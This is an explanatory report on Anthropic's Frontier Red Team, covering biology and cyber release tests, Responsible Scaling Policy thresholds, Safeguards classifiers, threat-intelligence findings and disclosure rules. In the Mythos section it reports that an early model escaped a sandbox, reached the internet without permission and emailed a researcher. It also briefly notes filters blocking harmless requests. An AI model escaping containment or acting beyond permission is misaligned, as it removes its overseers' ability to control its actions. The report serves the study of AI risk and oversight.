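TIME reported in March 2026 that an unclear result from a controlled biology trial had delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. Anthropic released the model on 24 February 2025.

The trial was probably one in which Claude improved people's weapon plans without making any of them workable. According to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, outside experts who questioned the model also disagreed. Some thought it showed more knowledge of certain aspects of making weapons, while others thought it still made too many critical mistakes for an attack to succeed.

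Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the first tests had shown a complicated pattern of abilities, so the red team and the Alignment Stress-Testing team went through several rounds of criticism instead of the usual one, revising their analyses and challenging each other's assumptions. The company finally settled on ASL-2. A post about the launch, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, summed up the outcome as "Still ASL-2, but with better evaluations this time".

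TIME reported the delay a year later, and the story makes Anthropic look responsible by showing that its safety team can stop a launch. Booth writes in *Behind my first TIME cover* that he spent three days at the company's headquarters and interviewed nearly a dozen executives and researchers, so much of what he learned probably came from people with an interest in the company's reputation. But the story is easier to believe because Anthropic had already described the extra rounds of criticism in the system card when it released the model.

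The tests also had an effect that may have mattered more than the ten days. They led Anthropic to conclude that there was a substantial chance its next model would need ASL-3 protections, and the company kept preparing them, which it needed less than three months later.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. It had tested both in a planning trial like those for 3.7 Sonnet, and Deloitte again graded the plans.

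One group had only the internet, and two others also had one of the new models, with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Opus 4 stayed below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it could not rule out the level of help that calls for ASL-3.

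The groups were so small that the averages were uncertain by 11 to 13 points either way. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 63 / 22 = 2.9, which is over the limit. One more or one fewer weak participant could have made that difference. Sonnet 4 had more room, because the internet-only average would have had to fall to 15 percent for its ratio to reach 2.8 with the same score.

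The rest of the evidence was mixed. Opus 4 knew more than earlier models about some areas of biology and was better at using biology software, but its results on questions about weapons were uneven. None of this showed that the model was dangerous, but the policy let Anthropic keep ASL-2 only if it could make the case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic couldn't make that case.

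Anthropic said only that it had not been able to rule out that Opus 4 significantly improves someone's ability to obtain or use such weapons, and that it needed more study to settle the question. Goldman missed this distinction when she wrote that the ASL-3 label means a model does significantly improve that ability. The team also had to check whether Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, and the company was satisfied that it did not.

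It made sense for Anthropic to add protections before it was sure the model was dangerous, because it could remove them later but could not undo an attack. If the model turned out to be safe, the company would have blocked some questions and done some security work unnecessarily.

The decision was also easier to make because the protections were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety measures. If the ASL-3 measures had been unfinished in May, the company would have had to delay the model or break this commitment.

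Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, also made ASL-3 easier to reach by reducing the range of people the security measures had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only insiders working for a state with highly sophisticated methods. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control.

Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through a stolen copy. That is plausible for novices who have no way to run a stolen model. But the company made the change just before it had to meet the standard. The red team can report that a model needs ASL-3 but has no control over what ASL-3 requires.

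### The end of the pledge

Anthropic had promised to stop if a model crossed a threshold before the protections were ready. This situation never arose, and Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

Anthropic argued in version 3.0 that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if it stopped while others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Kaplan told TIME, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) said the change softened the safety framework's central commitment.

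Three narrower commitments replaced the pledge:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The commitment ends when the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection.
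- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The Next Web wrote that the company now promises only to match its competitors. This leaves out the first commitment and describes only the second. The omission may not matter much in practice, since a company whose rivals are only months behind can rarely be confident of a significant lead.

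The definition of "highly capable" limits the commitments further. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A biology result like Opus 4's therefore triggers none of the promises to delay, however alarming it is. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help novices make known weapons. But this is now a stated plan, and the red team can no longer cite a general rule that a model must wait.

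GovAI thought it better on balance for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to leave in place promises it wouldn't keep. Whether the change did any good would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was less comfortable, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could change the policy at any time, so its central principle was trust. He saw nothing in Anthropic's plans that seemed likely to bind it in an important way.

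Both are right about the text, and Anthropic could always have rewritten the old pledge too. But to release a model without adequate protections, it would have had to break or change a public promise under close public scrutiny, whereas now it has to publish an argument.

### Risk Reports

The company makes that argument in its Risk Reports, the other main change in version 3.0. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of all its public models, and of internal ones that pose significant extra risks. Each report must describe the threats, test results and protections, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

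Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and separate reviewers look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The order is the same as in February 2025.

The board and the trust must both approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", such as an argument that a model adds little danger because a rival already sells one just as capable. Without this rule, Amodei and the RSO could use a competitor's carelessness to justify almost any release. Anthropic also promised to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

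Version 3.2 gave the trust more power on 29 April 2026. The trust could now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic had to brief it regularly. The trust did not get a vote on each release.

A single Risk Report can cover several launches, because Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new model and releases models often. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, Fable 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. If a new public model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, Anthropic must explain how it changes the analysis, usually in the system card. Otherwise, the company can rely largely on what it has already written, as it did with Opus 4.8, which it judged not to exceed the abilities of its most capable existing model.

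This saves the testers from repeating work they would learn little from. But if the team underestimated the earlier model's capabilities, it will repeat the mistake with every later model that seems no more capable.

### Mythos and the missing threshold

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the model's tests, Anthropic gave less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to the overall risk. The model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for helping novices. Many of the tests no longer revealed much because the model scored so high on them, so Anthropic relied on judgement to conclude that catastrophic risk remained low.

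Yet Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability, for which the RSP has no threshold. In internal testing, Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws, some of which human reviewers had missed for decades. An early version also got out of a sandbox, reached the internet without permission and emailed the researcher in charge to say it had succeeded. The Next Web reported that the company limited the model to about 50 vetted partners, who would use it for defence.

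This was a much bigger restriction than the ten days in 2025, and no written rule required it. The case weakens the argument that test results matter only when a policy attaches a consequence to them. It also shows how much depends on the people in charge, because the same policy would have let them release the model.

Two months later, the company found a way to sell the technology as Fable 5, a version of Mythos with filters that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic released the 5.1 model in the same two forms, one for general use and one with fewer restrictions. Test results now help determine who may use which version, whereas the team's 2024 recommendation concerned a single set of protections for everyone.

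### Where is CB-2?

In February 2026, Anthropic defined CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, as a model being able to give significant help to attackers such as a moderately funded team with expert support. Version 3.3 changed the definition to a model being able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic called this a clarification, not a substantive change.

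The new wording is more precise, which makes it easier to design a test, but it also seems harder to meet. A model could give an expert team significant help by saving it months of work, yet be unable to replace the best specialist in the field. The resulting weapons could be just as dangerous. Anthropic published the new definition while its models were getting close enough to the threshold for the difference to matter.

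In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic gave two main reasons in the system card. The model's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. These weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace rare experts. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

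The decision therefore relied heavily on one the company had made three weeks earlier. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, pointed out how much that decision depended on tests with people. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since the one in the Opus 4.8 system card in May. Tests with people are better than automated ones at showing what a specialist could do with a model, but they take time to organise. At one release every three weeks, Anthropic can hardly run a large new trial for each model, and it is quicker to compare each model with the last.

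Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the system card. Anthropic responded by temporarily making its filters stricter than usual, to leave a wider margin against jailbreaks. The filters also blocked some harmless requests, and Anthropic worked on reducing that number while the stricter settings were in place.

### Does the team still run the release tests?

The red team almost certainly still runs some of the tests, but it shares the work with others. Anthropic described the team's role most clearly in February 2025, when it named it as the team that tests a model and writes the first report. Version 3.0 of the RSP refers only to "internal subject matter experts". In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic writes "we" throughout.

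The evidence that the team still has a role is strongest in cybersecurity. Anthropic's review of the break-ins during "our cybersecurity evaluations" was published under the Frontier Red Team's label. Anthropic probably wouldn't have given that job to a team that had stopped running such tests, although some of the tests used another company's test environment. In July 2026, Graham told Fox Business that the most important thing was to test early, "especially before these models and these agents make it out into the real world", as Revell reported.

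The red team's role in biology testing is less certain, because Anthropic may have moved some of that work to Safeguards. The planning trials that led to ASL-3 grew out of the red team's work, but the tests that placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 may well have been run by Safeguards, by both teams or mostly by contractors.

Other parts of the decision need people outside the team. Judging whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research requires figures from across the company. The Alignment teams assess whether a model would sabotage its makers, a question that now takes up much of the analysis. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

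The team's recommendation is probably now one of several that reach Amodei and the RSO. That is reasonable for a small team facing a new model every few weeks, but it makes responsibility harder to trace. If a model that Anthropic placed below CB-2 later proved to be above it, outsiders would not know which team had recommended release, or whether another team had opposed it.

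## How does it work with the Safeguards and threat-intelligence teams?

The Frontier Red Team's tests show Safeguards where Claude needs filters, and the threat-intelligence investigators report how people have misused it. Anthropic has described several cases in which one group used another's findings, but it has said little about who must act on a finding or how soon.

| Group | Main question | What it mostly works with | What it passes on |
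|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Red Team | What could a model do? | Models, often with their safeguards off | Test results that show where Anthropic needs filters |
| Safeguards | What may users do? | Usage rules, filters and bans | Suspicious conversations and accounts |
| Threat intelligence | What have people done? | Accounts and outside intelligence | Attackers' methods, for better rules and filters |

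All three kinds of work have played a part in biology. In March 2025, the red team reported that Claude was improving quickly in the subject and that Anthropic was developing protections, including a new type of filter. In May 2026, a biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military research institute. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the investigators linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The filter alone would not have revealed the platform.

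Other connections are harder to trace. Anthropic says on its *Threat Intelligence* web page that the investigators' findings improve its filters, policies and product safeguards, but it doesn't mention capability tests. It also doesn't say whether Safeguards can ask the red team for a test, or whether the testers can read users' conversations.

### Safeguards in August 2025

Anthropic's fullest description of the Safeguards team is *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The team had specialists in policy, enforcement, product design, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, though Anthropic did not say how many.

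The team writes the Usage Policy, the rules for what people may do with Claude. When it considers a possible harm, it looks at physical, psychological, economic and social effects, and at people's freedom to make their own choices. Outside experts in subjects such as terrorism and child safety test the rules with difficult requests. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic used this kind of testing to examine when Claude might give voters outdated information, and added a banner that sent them to an authoritative source.

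Safeguards also advises the teams that adjust Claude's behaviour in training. The team doesn't always want Claude to refuse. On self-harm, for example, Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude could respond sensitively instead of ending the conversation.

Before a release, Safeguards checks whether Claude follows the usage rules and treats different groups and political views consistently. It also works with governments and private companies to test uplift in cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, meaning how much the model adds to what someone could do without it. This overlaps with the red team's job. Anthropic says that Safeguards tests capabilities as well as protections, so the red team doesn't seem to be solely responsible for measuring what an unprotected model can do, with Safeguards measuring only what a user can still get past the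 filters. Anthropic doesn't explain how the two teams share the work.

Safeguards can sometimes find and fix a problem by itself. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in tests that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. The company built new ways to detect this and added the option to turn the tool off for suspicious accounts. Having one team do both the testing and the repair saves time, but the same people then judge both the danger and their own fix.

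After a model's release, Safeguards relies on classifiers, most of them versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training. Several can monitor the same conversation, each for a different kind of harm. If one of them detects an attempt to write malware, for instance, Anthropic can automatically give Claude extra instructions that steer its answer, or in a few cases stop it from answering. The team can also warn users or close their accounts.

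Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. For example, hundreds of similar political posts from one account may be part of a propaganda campaign, even if each post looks ordinary. Safeguards therefore uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises separate exchanges and then examines the summaries together. Threat intelligence looks for the most serious cases, partly by comparing unusual activity on Claude with outside reports and by watching hacker forums.

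### Changes in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026. His group developed defences against misuse and looked for weaknesses in them. In a farewell message quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Kara (2026), in *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety*, took his departure as a sign of growing government pressure on AI companies' safety work. One resignation is weak evidence for that, especially since Sharma wrote that he had seen the difficulty in himself as well as in the company.

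The next month, Anthropic finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Investigators can't easily reconstruct a user's project if the company kept no record of it. In September, Anthropic reported that some researchers had accessed Claude through services that didn't store their conversations. It concluded that it needed at least basic records to identify misuse, which could conflict with what some customers want.

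By June, Anthropic had added real-time filters to its most capable models to block prohibited hacking requests, such as help with ransomware. Defenders need some of the same skills as attackers, so the company began sending riskier but potentially legitimate work through a Cyber Verification Program. In September, it announced filters for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development.

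Verification requires Safeguards to judge the person as well as the request. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that it was uncomfortable for AI companies to make such value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Anthropic both sets and enforces the limits in most subjects.

### Constitutional classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are filters that Anthropic builds from written rules about what is dangerous and what is harmless. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, and the filter learns from these to tell the two apart. If a new danger appears, engineers can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for people to misuse Claude.

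The name comes from constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used in its early biology work. The classifiers are separate from Claude, so they can block an answer even when a user has persuaded Claude to give it.

Graham co-authored the research. An unofficial summary, *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team*, lists the classifiers among the methods that Sharma's group worked on. Research on the classifiers therefore seems to have involved both testers and defenders, although Graham's co-authorship doesn't show how much of the work he did.

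Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that Claude Opus 4's protections met the ASL-3 standard. The public version omits details that could have helped attackers.

Anthropic also let government specialists in the United States and Britain test its safeguards. It gave them versions of Claude ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with the classifiers' scores. The testers could see what the model was able to do and how much of it the filters stopped. With only the fully protected model, they could not have told whether a weak answer meant that the filter had worked or that the model lacked the knowledge.

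Anthropic designed its biology classifier mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. In two cases in the September 2026 report, researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that could have led to medicines or harmful substances. The classifier let most of this work through, which Anthropic said was "by design".

Filtering worked better against a bird-flu researcher whose project could have produced a more dangerous virus. Anthropic said the filters on its stronger models had limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning. The company concluded from these cases that filters could not reliably identify a skilled scientist's intentions and that it should offer its most advanced biology abilities only to users it had approved.

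### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented case of a capability test leading to a filter is in nuclear weapons, where Anthropic relied on government testers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had the specialists and the authority to use classified information.

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024 to find out whether someone could use the model for purposes such as developing a weapon. By November, the agency was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

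Anthropic shared what it had learned about finding and reducing risks from other weapons of mass destruction, and the NNSA adapted those methods to nuclear risks. The red team described the partnership in its March 2025 progress report. The results of the classified tests remain secret, so the public can't compare Claude's nuclear knowledge with its scores in biology.

#### From secret tests to a filter

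After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. The company's Policy and Safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier.

The two sides still had to test the classifier without exchanging secrets or users' private conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

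In August 2025, Anthropic published the preliminary results:

- The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts.
- It flagged none of the harmless ones.
- It labelled 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly.

The figures also imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier made mistakes only on harmful prompts, missing 5.2 percent of them, and those misses were 3.8 percent of all prompts (3.8 / 5.2 is about 0.73). If there were about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless.

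Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms will be rare in practice. If the classifier wrongly flagged nearly 4 percent of harmless conversations, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 80 right. Real users also ask far more harmless questions than harmful ones. If 10 out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones but also produce about 1,000 false alarms.

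#### On live traffic

Anthropic had already begun testing the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It reported that real conversations were more complicated than the artificial ones, but that the classifier still performed well. It did not publish accuracy figures for live use, and it would have struggled to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

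Some false alarms occurred when events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged conversations that had nothing to do with building one. Hierarchical summarisation, which examined the flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. A filter that sends suspicious conversations for further checking can tolerate more false alarms than one that immediately blocks the user.

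The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately alarming prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This was a useful surprise test, but such prompts are easier to catch than those of a weapons scientist who is trying to look harmless. Anthropic did not say whether these red teamers belonged to the Frontier Red Team.

The team's part in building the classifier is also unclear. Anthropic credits Policy and Safeguards, and the Frontier Red Team belonged to the policy division at the time, so some of the team's members may have helped. Anthropic published the full account on the team's Red blog, but it says the blog occasionally carries other teams' research.

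Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced AI. The Forum says in *AI-Nuclear Workstream* that it will publish material on the subject only after careful expert review. That caution is reasonable, but it makes it hard to tell whether other companies have built similar filters. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "previously worked" with the NNSA, which suggests that the joint project had finished, although the classifier may still be in use.

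### What the threat reports feed back

Anthropic published threat-intelligence reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The investigators found the cases in them, not the Frontier Red Team. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) introduced the August report as an account of both the misuse and Anthropic's response. The November report described a state-sponsored spying operation that used Claude to carry out much of a cyberattack. Anthropic later used that case to examine whether security specialists were properly measuring how dangerous attackers are.

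The investigators' work connected most clearly with the red team's own tests in September 2026. The investigators had found people using Claude to write software for rockets, drones and other conventional weapons. Safeguards added filters for such requests, and the red team developed tests of how well models could locate people and write guidance software for simulated drones.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the investigators' cases showed that people were already using AI for this work, and the team's simulations showed how quickly models were improving at it. The simulations did not directly measure uplift, and the cases could not show how much better the next model would be.

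The red team exists to find dangers before they appear. In biology, it was testing models years before Anthropic published its cases of possible misuse, but the published tests on conventional weapons accompanied evidence that people were already misusing Claude. The team may have studied these weapons privately before then, and it had less reason to prioritize them because the RSP has no threshold for them.

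Investigators also tend to see misuse of older or weaker models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse in the September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic may have prevented or missed some misuse of the stronger models, but their absence from the report shows why it can't rely on past cases to judge a new release.

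### The 832 banned accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking, covering the year from March 2025. The company had found the accounts through automatic detection and threat-intelligence work. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to identify the methods used. They did not say how many other accounts Anthropic had banned for hacking in the same period.

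According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic summarized each account's activity, then matched the hacking methods in it to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations in total. Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed and how much damage resulted or could have resulted.

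The researchers added these parts instead of multiplying them, so an account can attract attention even if its user has no harmful intent. Multiplication would give a score of zero to someone who accidentally used Claude to create a dangerous self-spreading program. The score therefore measures how concerned Anthropic should be, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

#### From 33 to 56 percent

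The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Anthropic took this as evidence that AI was helping attackers carry out more serious operations.

Malware was still the most common use, but more people were asking for help after breaking into a network. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside the network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 on the risk scale, against 46.8 for all 832. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives such techniques the most weight, which may account for part of the difference.

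An attacker's own skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. Whether someone used Claude through a chat window or a programming tool also made little difference. The most dangerous people had built software that let the model connect the stages of an attack with little human help.

The spying operation from November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, comparable to many medium-risk accounts. Neither the number of techniques nor the catalogue captured how independently Claude had worked. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says the company was discussing with MITRE how to add this kind of behaviour.

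#### How far to trust the increase

The rise is large, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. Choosing accounts with plenty of detail creates a similar problem, because the sample depends on how thoroughly Anthropic investigated each case.

In an invented example, there are 100 serious attackers and 200 minor ones in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic collects enough detail on 50 serious and 100 minor attackers, so serious attackers make up a third of its sample. In the second half, better detection lets it document all 100 serious attackers, but only 78 minor ones. The serious attackers' share of the sample rises to 56 percent (100 of 178), even though the number of each kind of attacker hasn't changed.

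The risk score is also new and draws partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers. If the classifiers improved during the year, scores could have risen even for people whose behavior hadn't changed. Outsiders would need the underlying records to check this, and Anthropic has good reason not to publish users' conversations or a guide to what its classifiers detect.

The figures also don't establish Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. The share of banned accounts that were risky rose, but the study does not give the total number of attackers in each half of the year. It also covers only people whom Anthropic caught using Claude, so it provides little evidence about attackers who used other models or avoided detection.

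Still, the shift towards work inside networks supports Anthropic's interpretation. The tasks people requested changed along with the scores, and better detection would not necessarily cause the change in tasks. The study is fairly good evidence that Anthropic found more serious misuse in the second half of the year, but weaker evidence of a similar increase among attackers generally.

#### Whose study was it?

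Anthropic published the study on the Frontier Red Team's Red blog and labelled its shorter summary "Policy" and "Frontier Red Team". The longer version does not list its authors' teams, but its evidence came from automatic detection and threat intelligence, so investigators may have done much of the work published under the red team's name.

The study blurs the line between the teams more through its method than its label. The researchers tried to measure how much Claude had contributed to the harm, which is close to what the red team measures in an uplift test. They studied real attackers and real targets, which no laboratory test can fully reproduce. But they had no comparison group, so they could not know what the same people would have managed without Claude.

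Anthropic used the results to improve its defences. It updated its classifiers to detect techniques common among high-risk accounts and expanded its probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. It also began developing ways to detect models that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves.

The findings should also matter to the red team's tests, because they suggest that the most dangerous real attackers were building the kind of tools Claude had needed in the simulated networks of early 2025. Anthropic described changes to its filters after the study but did not say whether the red team had changed its tests.

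## Why does the team publish, and what does it hold back?

The Frontier Red Team publishes its findings so that governments, companies and other researchers can prepare for what AI models will soon be able to do. It holds back details that would help an attacker, and test questions that would be useless once a model had seen the answers. The team can usually disclose software flaws after a few months because someone can fix them, but it may have to keep information about dangerous biology secret indefinitely.

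### The duty to publish

Graham told Goldman that he knew of no other team with the explicit job of finding such risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them". He thought the public needed to know. He made a similar case under oath at a hearing in December 2025, where he described the team's job as building "an early warning system" and helping the world prepare as far ahead as possible (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, official hearing record, 2026).

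Clark also told Goldman that he hoped publishing would inspire other people to work on the same risks and build a community around them. Anthropic similarly used the team's July 2026 report on Claude's break-ins to encourage other AI companies to review their own tests.

Publicity also helps Anthropic in Washington, as its critics point out. Neither Graham nor Clark told Goldman how soon the team must publish or on what grounds Anthropic can withhold a finding. Without such rules, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic withheld a finding for safety or out of embarrassment.

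Some secrecy also protects the tests. Clark said he trusted the team's harder hacking tests because Anthropic had never published them, so no model could have learned the answers in training. But other researchers can't repeat a secret test, so they have to take Anthropic's word for both the score and the difficulty.

### The Red blog

Goldman dated the launch of the team's blog, Red, to August 2025, but its earliest posts are from June. Anthropic may have put the site online before announcing it, or added older posts at the launch.

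Anthropic modelled the blog on the informal research updates of its Alignment Science and Interpretability teams, and hoped to reach policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers. Staff can publish an informal post as soon as they have written it, while a journal article may wait months for outside reviewers. The drawback is that no outsider has to approve the methods first.

The posts also name the people who do the work, which the team's web page does not. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 26 authors. The team had 15 researchers four months earlier, so some of the authors probably came from other teams. Newton Cheng, the head of cybersecurity testing in 2024, was the first author of *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026), which describes new tests of how well models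 can turn a flaw into an attack.

In mid-2026, the team's posts began to appear on Anthropic's main research pages. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) came out on the Red site on 8 June and is now on the main pages too. Anthropic also published the July report on the break-ins and the September study of conventional weapons on the main pages. The Red site still hosts a public record of the software flaws Claude has found.

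### What the posts are about

Anthropic counted 38 posts by the team in November 2026. At least 22 posts since June 2025 are identifiable from Anthropic's pages and press reports:

| Subject | June–December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and cryptography | 4 | 12 |
| Autonomy and robotics | 3 | 0 |
| Biology | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 0 |
| Conventional weapons and surveillance | 0 | 1 |
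| Total | 9 | 13 |

The 2026 column includes four undated posts that the team featured on its page in November. It excludes three mid-year robotics posts because Anthropic listed them without naming a team.

Cybersecurity was the subject of 4 of the 9 earlier posts and 12 of the 13 later ones, or 12 of 16 if the robotics posts were the team's. The missing posts could change those proportions considerably. But if Anthropic's total of 38 includes all 22 posts counted here, at least 16 of the 38, or 42 percent, were about cybersecurity.

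The only biology post dates from September 2025, but Anthropic's *Research* page still listed biosecurity among its subjects in July 2026, so the lack of later posts doesn't show that the team stopped working on biology. Cybersecurity findings are easier to publish, so the number of posts on each subject better reflects what the team can safely discuss than how it spends its time.

### Why biology stays secret

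Anthropic withheld the questions and scores from its 2023 biology project. That year it also proposed a way to report dangerous AI abilities, modelled on software security.

The comparison with software is imperfect. The details of a software flaw are mostly harmless once the company has repaired it and its customers have installed the repair. An AI company can filter information about a virus from its own model's output, but the same information remains dangerous in a rival's model or in one that anyone can download, so there is no obvious date after which Anthropic could safely publish it.

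As a compromise, the team has published results without the dangerous content. For the planning trials of early 2025, Anthropic gave the average scores and the pass mark but did not describe the mistakes in the plans. Readers could see how much Claude had helped, but they couldn't check whether the graders had marked the plans sensibly.

Graham told Goldman that the team had "worked out a bunch of kinks" about which information was too sensitive to share and who was responsible for dealing with it. He didn't explain how the team decides. Anthropic has been much more specific about software.

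### Rules for software flaws

In February 2026, the team reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, according to Fortune (2026). If the team had published the details immediately, attackers would have had a list of targets, but permanent secrecy would have left users unaware of the danger and put less pressure on the people who could fix the flaws.

Anthropic's current rules date from 6 March 2026. On the same day, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, described 22 flaws that Claude had found in the browser in two weeks. The rules cover open-source software, which anyone can inspect, and closed software that Anthropic has permission to test. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets these targets:

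- Anthropic tells the software's maintainers about a flaw as soon as possible. It shares details publicly after 90 days or when a repair is available, whichever comes first, and may allow 14 more days if the maintainers are making progress.
- If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the maintainers have seven days to repair it or limit the damage, with a possible extension of another seven.
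- If the maintainers don't respond within 30 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator. The original deadline still applies.
- After a repair comes out, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing the full technical details.

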